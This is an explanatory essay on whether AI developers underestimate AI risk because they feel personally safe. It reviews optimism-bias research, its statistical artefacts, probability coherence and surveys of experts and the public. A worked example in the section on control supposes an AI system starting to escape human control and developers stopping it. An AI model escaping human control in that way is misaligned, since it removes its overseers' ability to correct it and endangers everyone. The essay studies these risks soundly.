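# Do AI researchers and developers underestimate risk because they feel personally safe?

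## The question and the basic ideas

Optimism bias, which psychologists also call unrealistic optimism, is the tendency to judge bad outcomes less likely, or good ones more likely, than the facts warrant. Researchers have studied it mostly by asking people about their chances of illness, divorce or a car crash. In 2018 Andrew Critch, an artificial intelligence (AI) safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested that it might also lead people who build AI systems to think their systems are safer than they are.

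Developers could be too optimistic about the safety of their own systems compared with other people's, or they could accept that their system will endanger some people but believe that it would "never have effects drastic enough to affect them".

Critch wrote this for a research agenda on how AI could cause human extinction, but removed it at the request of a prospective coauthor, who feared that academic AI researchers knew too little cognitive science to follow it. The prospective coauthor then did not join the paper. The published agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), attributes people's poor grasp of extinction risk to other causes. Quoting Jason Matheny, it lists trouble with very large and very small numbers, trouble with events that have never happened, and the lack of visible profit for individuals who pay to prevent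 such events. Critch posted the omitted pages in December 2024 as *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), and still stood by them.

The passage concerns a team that has built what Critch calls a prepotent system, meaning AI that humanity as a whole could not stop from transforming the world once it is deployed. The team must decide whether the system's behaviour is compatible with human survival. Critch argued that, without a mature science to settle the matter, they would rely on intuitive readings of their test results, which would be open to bias. The biases he listed include optimism bias; the sunk-cost fallacy, which keeps teams attached to a failing design; and the mere-exposure effect, by which people warm to whatever they see often.

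Critch offered no data on AI developers. The supporting evidence comes from psychological studies of events such as cancer and car accidents, and applying it to AI developers is an inference. No study seems to have measured how invulnerable they feel. The psychological finding is also disputed, as *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) attributes the usual laboratory result to statistical artefacts. One reader of Critch's post replied that it left out the most important bias, motivated reasoning, which can lower risk estimates even in people who do not feel safe.

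### Why developers' judgements matter

When a company releases an AI product, it may rely largely on its developers' own sense of the danger. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf), found that they were generally aware of the risks that come with agents and with real-world use. But their awareness was limited by their individual judgement, their past experience with non-agentic AI, and what their own organisation knew. They also lacked resources for assessing risk and mature ways of controlling it. If feeling safe distorts a developer's judgement, there may be little in place to correct it.

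Organisations can make the underestimation of risk worse. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies the lessons of past engineering disasters to AI, argues that organisations often underestimate risk systematically and end up with an illusion of control, while knowledge of the hazards is scattered among departments. Its standard example is the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Its AI example is a model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients and used the cost of patients' past care as a proxy for how ill they were. The developers worried explicitly about bias but missed it because their choice of proxy hid it. The developers were not the patients, which fits the hypothesis, but nothing suggests that this is why they missed the bias.

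*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reported that experts disagreed about how likely humans are to lose control of advanced AI. It also noted that heads of AI companies had joined researchers in signing a statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. The signatures are evidence against the simple view that developers feel untouchable. But the statement gives no probability, and a chief executive could sign it while regarding the company's own systems as an exception, which is the first half of what Critch suspected.

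### Optimism, control and exposure

Unrealistic optimism comes in two forms. Comparative optimism is judging oneself to be at lower risk than the average comparable person. *What is unrealistic optimism?* (Jefferson, Bortolotti and Kuzmanovic, 2017) gives the example of divorce. If 70% of people think they are less likely to divorce than the average person, some of them are presumably wrong, but the figure does not show which ones. Absolute optimism is giving a probability that is too favourable compared with the actual outcome or rate, as when a student expects an A and gets a C.

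A person can be too optimistic about how their risk compares with other people's without underestimating the risk itself. Jefferson and colleagues describe a woman who believes she is less likely than other women to get breast cancer but still puts her own risk higher than a risk calculator would. In an invented AI example, a developer puts the chance of a serious accident at 2% for their own company's systems and 10% for a rival's, when the true figure is 1% for both. The developer wrongly rates their own company as safer than the rival, yet overestimates the danger from both. So evidence that developers rate their own systems safer than others' would not by itself show that they underestimate risk in absolute terms.

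Psychologists have called the comparative effect an "illusion of unique invulnerability", which implies that people misjudge their own risk. Shepperd, Carroll and colleagues (2002), in *Exploring the Causes of Comparative Optimism*, prefer "comparative optimism" because it does not imply that anyone has checked the estimates against an objective standard, or specify whether people misjudge their own risk or the average person's. They interpret the evidence as showing that the gap arises mainly, though not entirely, from people overestimating the risk to others. Perceived invulnerability is narrower than comparative optimism. It is the belief that a hazard will not harm oneself, whatever it does to others, and the second half of Critch's suggestion is about this belief.

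Perceived control is how far people believe that they or their group can act to prevent a harm. Someone who stays at home during an epidemic, confident that this will keep the virus away, has high perceived control. Perceived control can be accurate. Staying at home does lower the chance of infection, and AI developers can test a system before they release it.

The illusion of control is by definition a mistake. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, used the phrase for an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, give the example of a lift passenger who hammers on a "door close" button despite knowing that the building's managers have disabled it. In Langer's best-known experiment, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets.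 Some chose their ticket, and others took the one the experimenter handed them. When the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96. Later experiments mostly failed to find that choosing makes people think they are more likely to win. A resale price is in any case an imprecise measure of that belief, since it also reflects attachment to the ticket and fear of having sold the winner.

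Personal exposure, finally, is how likely a person is to be among those harmed if the hazard occurs. A family living below a dam has high exposure to its collapse; the engineer who lives on the hill above has almost none. In symbols,

P(I am harmed) = P(the hazard occurs) × P(I am harmed, given that it occurs),

and personal exposure is the last term. The engineer may be quite right to feel safe. Feeling safe becomes a problem only if it also lowers the engineer's estimate of the first term on the right, the chance that the dam fails.

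### What "a 5% chance of extinction" commits a person to

Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can calculate the probability of extinction by counting past cases. An estimate of it is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person believes that something will happen. People often use such numbers for one-off events. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* mentions the first heart transplant patient, whose surgeon put the chance of survival at 70% with no earlier operations to count.

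The classic way to define a person's degree of belief is with a bet. *Interpretations of Probability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces this account to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. On this account, a person believes in an event to degree p if p is the price at which they would as readily buy as sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who says an event has a 5% chance should regard $5 as the fair price of a ticket that pays $100 if it happens.

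People who quote such figures often overlook that the figures must be consistent with one another. If AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone this century, then it has at least a 5% chance of killing a billion or more people this century, because extinction is one way for that to happen. The chances of separate routes to extinction also cannot add up to more than the total. Suppose someone who gives 5% to extinction overall also gives 3% to extinction by accident and 4% to extinction by deliberate misuse, and counts these as separate cases. Using tickets that pay $100 if the event happens, an opponent could sell that person one ticket on each route, for $3 and $4, and buy from them a ticket on extinction by either route for $5. The person loses $2 whatever happens, because the payouts cancel. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they call probabilities that rule it out coherent.

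A person's probabilities can be coherent and still wildly wrong. Calibration is a more demanding test. It requires that about one in twenty of the events to which a person gives a 5% chance actually happen. This test cannot be applied to a single extinction forecast. If the century ends without extinction, that is what someone who said 5% thought very likely, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to check the forecast. Absolute optimism about extinction therefore cannot be checked directly against outcomes, as optimism about exam grades can.

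Betting has the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, during the solar eclipse of August 1999 a man in Britain bet that the world would end. He stood to win a million pounds, which would probably have been useless to him if he had won. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* add that a bet cannot reveal a person's probability for an event that nobody could verify. The usual fix is to ask what price the person considers fair, whether or not they would ever place the bet. This keeps the definition workable, but nobody then stands to lose money on a careless answer about extinction.

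The estimate still matters for decisions. The philosopher Frank Ramsey observed that in a sense every decision is a bet, and a developer who believes the 5% estimate and votes to release the system anyway has accepted those odds on behalf of everyone else. With about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a 1% chance to 80 million. A bias that shifted an estimate between these two figures would be hard to notice in conversation, but it would change the expected toll by 320 million deaths.

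Risk estimates can also refer to different events. ARCHES quotes a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at the machine-learning conference NIPS the year before. Their median answer was 5%, but the question was about an "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction only as an example, and it assumed that machines outdo human workers at every task.

### Three kinds of harm

AI harms differ in how much room they leave for the thought "not me", and it is worth sorting them on that basis.

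Some harms, such as job loss, fraud and discrimination, affect some people and not others. The flawed hospital model is another example. A well-paid developer may correctly believe that they have low exposure to many of these harms, though a programmer can lose work to a system they helped build. Other harms are catastrophes that kill many people but not everyone, such as a pandemic that someone engineers with the help of AI. Everyone has a high but not certain chance of being harmed by these, and a person with money and a remote house might well expect to survive.

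Human extinction is the clearest example of a shared hazard, one that harms everyone if it occurs. Personal exposure to such a hazard is 1, so my chance of dying from it equals the chance that it happens. Critch thought that extinction by AI fell "squarely" within the domain of optimism bias because it would kill the people who deployed the system. This seems too quick, because the experiments Critch relied on compare a person's own risk with that of their peers, and if everybody dies there is no difference for a bias to exaggerate. Nobody can coherently believe that AI will kill all humans except themselves, but a developer can believe that the system would never go that far, or that another company's system might and theirs would not. Both of Critch's versions survive the objection, but only as beliefs about the system, not about who would escape.

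The boundaries are not sharp. Critch and Krueger focused on extinction rather than global catastrophes in general because it is a concrete outcome that almost everyone agrees is bad. But they also thought that present-day problems such as fairness could become matters of survival as AI grew more capable. The Singapore document defines loss of control as AI operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. Loss of control is a route to harm that could end in any of the three.

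### Whose estimates

Five groups matter for testing the hypothesis. Published AI researchers have written papers in the field, but many have never released a product. Staff of AI companies build and release the systems, so Critch's worry applies most directly to them. Safety researchers work on preventing AI from causing harm, and they may be academics or company employees, so the groups overlap. Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, regardless of their knowledge of AI. The fifth group is the general public.

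All five are equally exposed to extinction, so differences in exposure cannot explain any differences in their estimates of that risk. Differences in perceived control might, because an engineer at an AI company can picture halting a release and a member of the public cannot. Exposure to fraud or job loss does vary, so a low estimate of those risks from company staff could reflect their own comfortable position. It could also reflect what they know about the systems, and comparing the groups' estimates alone cannot separate the two explanations.

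## How feeling safe could change a risk estimate

A person's risk of harm is the probability of the event multiplied by their personal exposure. Feeling safe could lead them to underestimate either factor, but only a mistake about the event's probability is a mistake about the hazard itself.

### When only some people are harmed

Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI destroys jobs on a large scale over the next twenty years, and that 30% of workers would lose their jobs if it did. The average worker's risk is then 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. An AI researcher accepts both figures but thinks that people in their own position would have only a 5% chance of losing their jobs, which makes their own risk 0.4 × 0.05 = 2%, a sixth of the average worker's. The 5% may be too low, but that would be an error about who would lose their jobs, and the researcher would still correctly put the chance of large-scale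 job losses at 40%.

The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* describes a December 2025 survey of American household heads, in which 10% were worried about losing their own job to AI, while 60% expected AI to bring layoffs or fewer workers in their industry. In trade, manufacturing and transportation, the figures were 3% and 65%. These answers can all be reasonable, because if layoffs reach one worker in twenty, a person can be sure they are coming and still not worry much.

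A survey can test whether people are too optimistic about the second factor, separately from the first, by asking them to assume the event has happened. In *Comparative optimism about infection and recovery from COVID‐19*, respondents compared themselves with the average person of their age and gender on questions that began "If you get infected". On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive scores meant they thought their own risk was lower, they averaged 0.12 for needing hospital treatment, 0.33 for intensive care and 0.43 for a ventilator.

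A second check compares people's average estimate of their own risk with their average estimate for a typical person. Fischhoff et al. analysed a national survey from November 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks, in which a random sample of Americans estimated the probability of eight events for themselves and for the "average American". Because the sample was random, the two averages should be about the same. If AI researchers, on average, put their own chance of losing their job well below the average researcher's, the same comparison would reveal an error, but not whether it lay in their estimates for themselves or for their colleagues.

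### When everyone is harmed

The difference between the average person's risk and a respondent's own is P(event) multiplied by the difference in their exposure, meaning their chance of being harmed if the event happens. Everyone's exposure to extinction is 1, so the difference in risk is zero and comparative optimism, the belief that one's own risk is below average, doesn't apply. A respondent who feels safer from extinction than the facts warrant can be wrong only about P(event).

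The argument holds strictly for extinction and very little else. A catastrophe that killed 99% of humanity would leave about eighty million survivors, and a wealthy person with a well-stocked shelter could expect to be one of them. Expert survey questions also tend to cover more than extinction. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses for comparison, the question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. People would survive disempowerment, and a developer might imagine keeping some influence when others lost theirs.

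A researcher can also be personally safe without underestimating the risk if the danger is far enough off. For example, a 60-year-old who gives a high probability to extinction around 2100 can still expect to die of something else first.

A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity lies between job loss and extinction, because its risk is shared widely but unequally. If the chance of one is 20%, the average person's risk of dying in it is 2%. Someone who believes that money and a remote house would cut their own chance of dying if it happened from 10% to 2% puts their overall risk at 0.4%. The risk from COVID-19 was also shared widely but unequally. In *Motivational factors were more important than perceived risk or optimism*, respondents rated the risk to others 0.42 standard deviations higher than the risk to themselves, a medium-sized gap.

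Some evidence suggests that the gap between how people rate their own risk and their peers' risk shrinks when protection is shared. Hatfield and Job (2001), in *Optimism bias about environmental degradation*, asked 120 students how likely they and their average peer were to be affected by environmental hazards. Some judged a general hazard, such as air pollution, and others judged a specific consequence, such as breathing problems caused by it. Those who judged general hazards named more precautions that protect many people at once, such as using fewer ozone-damaging chemicals, and showed less optimism bias. Precautions against an AI catastrophe also mostly protect many people at once, since a safety test that prevents a disaster prevents it for everyone. But the study asked students about environmental hazards, so applying its findings to AI developers is an inference.

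### Control, and trust in one's own system

Comparative optimism therefore cannot lower an estimate of extinction risk. Feeling safe might lower it in some other way, but a consistent person who feels safe from a hazard that would kill everyone must think the hazard unlikely. The feeling can explain the low estimate only if it comes from something other than that belief.

Developers may feel safe because they believe their own group can control the hazard. That belief can reasonably affect a risk estimate, since the probability of a disaster depends on what people will do to prevent it. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system starts to escape human control in a way that would end in extinction, and an 80% chance that the developers would stop it in time. The engineer's estimate of the risk is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. If developers would really succeed only half the time,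 the right figure is 5%. The engineer could make this error despite knowing the system itself very well, because the error is entirely in the belief about control.

The psychological evidence that feeling safe changes risk estimates is weaker than it looks, because most of it concerns control over one's own risk. In *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?*, Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd reviewed studies that recorded people's risk estimates for themselves and for others separately. People who felt more in control gave lower estimates for themselves, but only sometimes gave lower estimates for others.

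If a sense of control lowers developers' risk estimates, those estimates should rise when a survey question takes the control away. Researchers could ask developers for the probability of extinction as things stand, and then for the probability if nobody could halt a system after its release. The engineer above would answer 2% and then 10%. Respondents with more faith in their group's control should differ from the rest mainly on the first question. Nearly identical answers to the two questions would count against this explanation, as would equally low estimates from people who felt they had no influence over AI. Even a clear result would show only that the estimates depend on a belief about control, which might be correct.

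Developers may also trust their own system more than their rivals'. Any one of them could be right, though they cannot all have the safest system. This trust alone changes an estimate of the total risk surprisingly little. If five companies each had an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. A developer who thought their own company perfectly safe, and was right about the other four, would get 7.8%. A developer who also thought the rivals reckless, and gave each of them 5%, would get 18.5%, nearly double the true 9.6%. Favouring their own company can therefore lead developers to overestimate the danger to the world, and to conclude that their company should build the technology first.

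If trust in their own side lowers people's risk estimates, staff at several companies should each rank their own employer safest. If they all picked the same company, including those who work elsewhere, that company might simply be safer. If staff ranked their own employer no better than the others, that would be evidence against this explanation. Surveys so far have included related questions but not this one. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* draws on a 2024 survey of 1,013 American experts, found through the programmes of AI conferences. Of those at private companies, 39% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of those at colleges and universities. Trust in one's own side would produce this gap, but so would better knowledge of company safety work, and the question was about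 companies in general.

### Answering the public question from a private outlook

When asked how likely a disaster is, a person may instead answer an easier question, such as how their own future looks. In the job-loss example, the researcher would then say 2% when the considered answer was 40%.

For extinction, substituting personal risk for everyone's risk should in principle make no difference, because a person's chance of dying in an AI-caused extinction equals the chance that it happens. The substitution can distort an estimate only if people rely on a vague sense that their lives are going well and will continue to, rather than on a probability. That sense is not evidence about AI, so an estimate based on it is unfounded even if it happens to be accurate.

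Lo, Jensen and Lee (2025) found in *Risk targets* that respondents judged risks to be lower for people closer to themselves and higher for distant ones, whatever the hazard. This makes the swap between personal and public risk more plausible. Someone who judged extinction the same way might put the chance of dying in it at 1% and the chance of it happening at 5%. Those estimates would be incoherent, since extinction would kill them too, but they would also show that feeling safe had lowered only the personal estimate.

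A better test is to ask a random half of respondents about their own prospects before they estimate the risk, and the other half afterward, and see whether the first half gives lower estimates. If feeling safe lowers risk estimates, the estimates should also vary with things unrelated to AI, such as health or job security. Surveys can also measure how unaffected people feel. *The bright side of pessimism*, an Italian study that separated personal optimism from pessimism about the nation, included the statement "What happens in Italy does not change my life", which respondents rated from 1 to 7. A survey of developers could include a version about AI.

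Large gaps between private and public answers count against the route because they mean people are keeping the two questions apart. The Boston Fed figures have such a gap. The gap is smaller among AI experts. In the Pew survey, 76% of them expected AI to benefit them personally, and 56% expected it to have a positive effect on the United States. Their first answer could still have influenced the second, and only the order test would show whether it did.

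### Giving the threat less thought

People may also spend little time on a danger that does not feel personal, and extinction may not feel personal even though they would die too.

This route lowers estimates only if people who have hardly thought about the question assume that things will carry on as usual. Otherwise, they have no particular reason to give a low number and might as easily say 50%. People plausibly would assume this about an event that has never happened.

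As this explanation predicts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. But the worry may have come first, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. Before the public event at Harvard began, its audience put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, compared with a mean of 16.2% among the researchers in the 2023 survey. A test would have to change how much people think about the risk. If experts who spend an hour working step by step through possible paths to disaster raise their estimates more than experts who spend the hour on something else, lack of thought was keeping their estimates down. If their estimates stay the same or fall, it was not. A higher estimate after an hour of imagining disasters may still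 be less accurate.

A related account concerns people whose estimates are already high. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, addresses the objection that the builders of a lethal technology would die too. Part of its answer is a guess that many executives and engineers acknowledge the danger without feeling it. One of its examples is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe between 10 and 25 percent. If the guess is right, the lack of feeling hasn't changed the estimates people state, but it has made those estimates affect their actions less. That would be a different problem from the one Critch suspected, and looking for low estimates would not reveal it.

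### The developer is in danger too

The same facts about exposure can support the opposite prediction, because people who would die in an AI catastrophe they caused have a strong reason to be careful. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) that the institutions developing AI will probably be careful, since extinction would be just as bad for them as for everyone else. This was one of his reasons for estimating a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future.

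Some evidence suggests that people lose their optimism when a threat feels close. In an experiment that Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd describe, students who believed they were being tested for a serious medical condition stopped rating themselves safer than the average student once they learned that the result was moments away. Human extinction from AI has no known date, so this effect may not correct researchers' optimism about it. Still, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 70% of the researchers who answered a question about AI safety research wanted it to have a higher priority than it had, which would be surprising if they felt invulnerable.

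However, fear need not produce caution. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two developers racing for a prize that only the winner gets. If one holds back, the other deploys, and a disaster would harm both equally. Each developer therefore faces the same harm whether or not it deploys, so only the prize affects its decision. This result depends on the assumption that the rival will go ahead regardless. Tan acknowledges that in an earlier model of the stage before a race begins, both sides could stably hold back if the expected harm was greater than the advantage of being first. But where Tan's assumption holds, a developer who thinks the risk is enormous will race just like one who thinks it negligible, so nobody can infer from a company's continued building that it thinks the risk is low.

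Feeling threatened could raise or lower a developer's risk estimate. A frightened developer might look harder for dangers and report a higher probability. But if fear also makes developers more careful, and that care works, the danger really is smaller and a lower estimate is correct. A survey would therefore have to record how threatened developers feel and what they think their colleagues will do about the threat, as well as their probability estimates. The prediction that fear makes developers more careful is wrong if those who feel most threatened take no more care than the rest.

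### Low estimates

The size of a risk estimate does not show whether feeling safe affected it in any of these ways. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that human estimates have ranged from 0% to 100%, and that superforecasters and domain experts differ by roughly a factor of ten. At least one of those groups is badly wrong, but the gap does not show which. Kauk also asked 241 AI language models a survey question about existential risk. Their median answer was 10%, but this does not settle the matter either, because the models learned from what people have written.

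Even for ordinary risks such as divorce, only a group's answers can reveal comparative optimism, and that test doesn't work for extinction because everyone would face the same outcome. A developer who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% may have good arguments, may have been drawn to the work because they already thought it safe, or may have a salary that depends on thinking so. An estimate could be evidence of bias if it changes with something irrelevant to the danger, such as the order of the questions or the name of the company that built the system.

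## Measuring unrealistic optimism without being misled

The members of a group can't, on average, be safer than the group's average, so if they rate themselves that way on average, some of them seem to be mistaken. Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, turned this reasoning into a test, and most of the later evidence for an optimism bias comes from versions of that test.

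In the first of two studies, Weinstein gave 258 students a list of 42 events and asked them to compare their own chances of each with those of their classmates. Some events were pleasant, such as owning a home and living past eighty, and others were unpleasant, such as dropping out of college, having gum problems and attempting suicide. On average, the students rated their own chances as higher than their classmates' for the pleasant events and lower for the unpleasant ones, and the differences were too large to attribute to chance (p < 0.001).

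A separate group rated how common and controllable the events were, among other things. The more common a pleasant event seemed, the more the students claimed an above-average chance of it. Perceived control mattered too. An event's desirability did not significantly predict the students' answers once the analysis included the other ratings, which is odd if their optimism came from wishful thinking.

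Weinstein's second study tested another explanation, that people think of the things in their own favour and forget that others have just as many. Some students listed the factors that affected their chances, and a second group read these lists before making their own ratings. The readers were less optimistic about themselves, though the bias did not disappear. So part of the effect came from ignorance about other people. An AI developer who rates their own company as unusually safe might likewise know its test procedures in detail and almost nothing about a rival's.

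### One question or two

The direct method uses a single comparison. In the typical version that Harris and colleagues describe, students rate how likely they are to get heart disease compared with the average student of their age and sex, on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). Researchers interpret a group average below zero for a bad event as comparative optimism.

With the indirect method, people estimate their own risk and the average person's risk separately, and the researcher subtracts one from the other. *Do unbiased people act more rationally?* (Izydorczak, Dolinski and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to six surveys from the summer of 2020, covering 2,409 people in Germany, Italy, Poland and the United States. Respondents rated the chance of catching COVID-19 from 1 to 11 for themselves and for an average fellow citizen, and in five of the surveys for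 an average friend or neighbour too. About 52% gave themselves the lower risk, 33% gave equal risks and 15% gave themselves the higher one. The paper calls these groups optimists, realists and pessimists, but the labels don't show whether the answers were accurate, since a "pessimist" who worked on a hospital ward may really have faced a higher risk.

Separate estimates have the advantage of showing where a gap comes from. An answer of −2 on the direct scale could mean that a person rates their own risk as low or everyone else's as high.

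The two methods can also give different answers about which events people are most optimistic about. Suppose someone puts the risk of a rare disease at 1% for the average person and 0.5% for themselves. Subtraction gives a gap of only half a percentage point, but on the direct scale they might well choose −2, since their risk is half the average. For a common illness they say 60% and 50%, which gives a gap of ten points but perhaps a direct answer of −1. *Perceived event frequency and the optimistic bias* reports this kind of conflict in two experiments. As events became more common, the bias shrank when people compared themselves directly with a peer and grew when they judged the two risks separately. A researcher who expects AI developers to be optimistic about a rare catastrophe would therefore be more likely to find that optimism with the direct method.

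The time period asked about also matters. In *Comparative optimism about infection and recovery from COVID‐19*, most of the 645 British adults thought they were less likely than their peers to catch the virus within a month. But about half thought they were more likely than their peers to catch it within a year, and the group as a whole was pessimistic on the longer-term questions.

### How people with no bias can look biased

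In a paper that shares its main title with Weinstein's, Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, argued that the usual results can come from people who have no bias at all. Suppose a disease will strike 5 people out of 100, and everyone already knows their own fate. The average risk is 5%. The 95 people who will stay healthy have a risk of zero, which is a little below average, so each of them answers −1. The five who will fall ill choose the highest number available, +3. The group's average is

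(95 × −1 + 5 × 3) / 100 = −0.80.

A researcher using the direct method would report unrealistic optimism even though nobody has made a mistake. For the answers to average zero, the five would each have to answer +19, but the scale stops at +3. The same thing would happen in a survey of one engineer from each of 100 AI companies if five of the companies were heading for a serious accident and every engineer knew whether theirs was one of them.

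Harris and Hahn call this problem scale attenuation. It also affects real studies. Harris and colleagues cite one in which a scale from −4 to +4 produced a larger optimism effect than a scale from −100 to +100.

A second problem remains even if the scale has no limits. Suppose 5% of people will fall ill, and everyone reports the difference between their own risk and the average, so those who will fall ill say +95 and the others say −5. These answers average zero across the whole population. But a random sample of 25 people will include nobody who will fall ill about 28% of the time, and exactly one about 36% of the time. The sample average is below zero in both cases, so around 64% of studies this size would seem to find optimism. The rest would find pessimism, and their results would be further from zero on average. Pooling all the data would therefore fix the problem, but counting how many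 studies point each way would not.

The third problem is that people misjudge how common events are. Because a probability cannot go below 0% or above 100%, random errors tend to pull average estimates toward the middle of the scale, so people tend to overestimate rare events. Suppose a disease affects 5% of people, but everyone believes it affects 20%. Everyone takes a test that is positive for 80% of those who will get the disease and for 20% of those who won't. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for combining a general rate with personal evidence, people who test positive should put their own risk at 50%, and people who test negative at about 6%. Since 23% of people test positive, their estimates of their own risk average 16%. That is more than three times the true rate, so they are too pessimistic in absolute terms. But it is also lower than the 20% they give the average person, so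 they look comparatively optimistic. Asking about the two risks in separate questions doesn't help, since the gap appears in the separate answers.

This last artefact also affects comparisons between groups. If an AI disaster is improbable, people with only a vague idea of its probability will on average overestimate it more than people who know the subject well. Developers could therefore give lower estimates than the public without being biased, though bias could also be the reason.

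The three artefacts arise only when people know something that sets them apart from the average, which they usually do. Someone who has never smoked, for example, has good reason to think their risk of lung cancer is below average, because the average includes smokers.

If the artefacts explain the classic results, people should seem more optimistic about bad events the rarer those events are. They should seem pessimistic about rare good events, since most people will miss out on them and know it, whereas a real optimist should expect more than their share of good luck. Kruger found this pattern in research on egocentrism. People thought themselves less likely than average to experience rare events and more likely to experience common ones, whether the events were good or bad. Kruger proposed that people think about their own chances and neglect the other person's, which, like the artefacts,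 would explain the answers without assuming that people are hopeful.

### Five attempts to find what is left

Harris and colleagues ran five studies to see whether any optimism remained once they had dealt with the artefacts. The first stayed close to Weinstein's design but included more rare good events. At Cardiff University, 102 female students compared themselves with the average female student in their year on 40 events, using a scale from −5 to +5. They rated themselves less at risk of bad events (average −0.32), but also less likely to experience good ones (average −0.46). Among the good events, the average was +1.28 for owning a home and −1.52 for marrying a millionaire. How common the students thought an event was accounted for 58% of the variation between events, while how much they wanted it accounted for none.

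The other four studies gave everyone the same information about the odds and varied who would be affected. Studies 3 to 5 also varied whether the outcome was bad or neutral. In Study 2, 96 students looked at a grid of hospital beds in which black squares stood for beds contaminated with a deadly virus. Half estimated their own chance of getting a contaminated bed, and half estimated the chance for a student called Sarah. An optimism bias would have made the estimates for Sarah higher, but they were slightly lower. The data were 6 to 11 times more likely without an optimism bias than with one.

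In Study 3, Harris and colleagues asked 389 Americans about a container of toxic chemicals that might land on a city's water supply, and about dice throws that might cost somebody $100. Whether the victim was the respondent or someone else made no reliable difference to how likely people thought the outcome was. But people thought harmful outcomes more likely than harmless ones with the same odds, which is the opposite of optimism. The researchers call this a severity effect.

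Studies 4 and 5 used real money. Players would draw four times from a bag of six counters, putting the counter back each time, and would lose £5 if they drew the red one at least once. The true chance of losing is about 52%. In Study 4, people estimated it at 45.7% on average, while a group with no money at stake estimated the chance of drawing red at 37.2%. Bad arithmetic is a likelier explanation for the low estimates than optimism, because the group with no money at stake underestimated the odds even more. A researcher who compared only the 45.7% with the true figure could have mistaken the error for optimism about losing money. In Study 5, after the researchers had made it clearer who owned the money, people thought their own losses were more likely than other people's.

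These results are a strong reason not to cite the classic studies as proof of a motivated bias, but they are weaker evidence that no such bias exists. An engineer deciding whether ambiguous test results mean that an AI system is safe has much more room to pick out the encouraging facts and ignore the rest than someone looking at a grid of black and white squares.

### What the critique leaves standing

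Weinstein and three colleagues replied to the original critique in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (Shepperd, Klein and colleagues, 2013). They distinguished four types of claim that researchers had been confusing. A claim of optimism can be absolute or comparative, and it can concern an individual or a group. They argued that the statistical objections apply mainly to comparative optimism in groups, and that even there they are less serious than they look.

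The first part of the reply seems convincing, since the artefacts come from averaging people's comparisons of themselves with others. If 40% of a year's students expect a first-class degree and 15% get one, a limited rating scale doesn't explain the gap. But this defence only works when there is an independent measure of the thing people are supposed to be wrong about.

A measure of unrealistic optimism can mislead if it compares people's beliefs about one risk with data on another. *Unrealistic Optimism and Risk for COVID-19 Disease* (Gassen, Nowak and colleagues, 2021), a study from Texas, calculated clinical risk scores for 492 people and compared the scores with their beliefs. Those at high risk of severe illness knew that an infection would be dangerous for them, but thought they were less likely than others to become infected. This held after the researchers allowed for jobs and household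 size, and they took it as a sign of unrealistic optimism. However, the clinical score measures how ill a person would get, so it can't show whether people misjudged their chance of infection. The researchers conceded that the high-risk group might really have been less likely to catch the virus. The same mistake is possible with AI, since a system's score on a safety test is easy to obtain but may be a poor guide to the chance of a disaster.

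### Good news and bad news

Another line of research looks at how people change their minds. Tali Sharot and colleagues introduced the belief-update task in 2011, and Garrett and Sharot (2017) describe it in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*. People estimate their chances of suffering each of 80 unpleasant events, see how common the event is among people like them, and then estimate again. A rate of 30% is good news for someone who guessed 40% and bad news for someone who guessed 20%. The usual finding is that people move further toward the published rate after good news than after bad. If this is a real bias, it could keep people optimistic despite the facts, and a developer might take a reassuring safety test more seriously than an alarming one.

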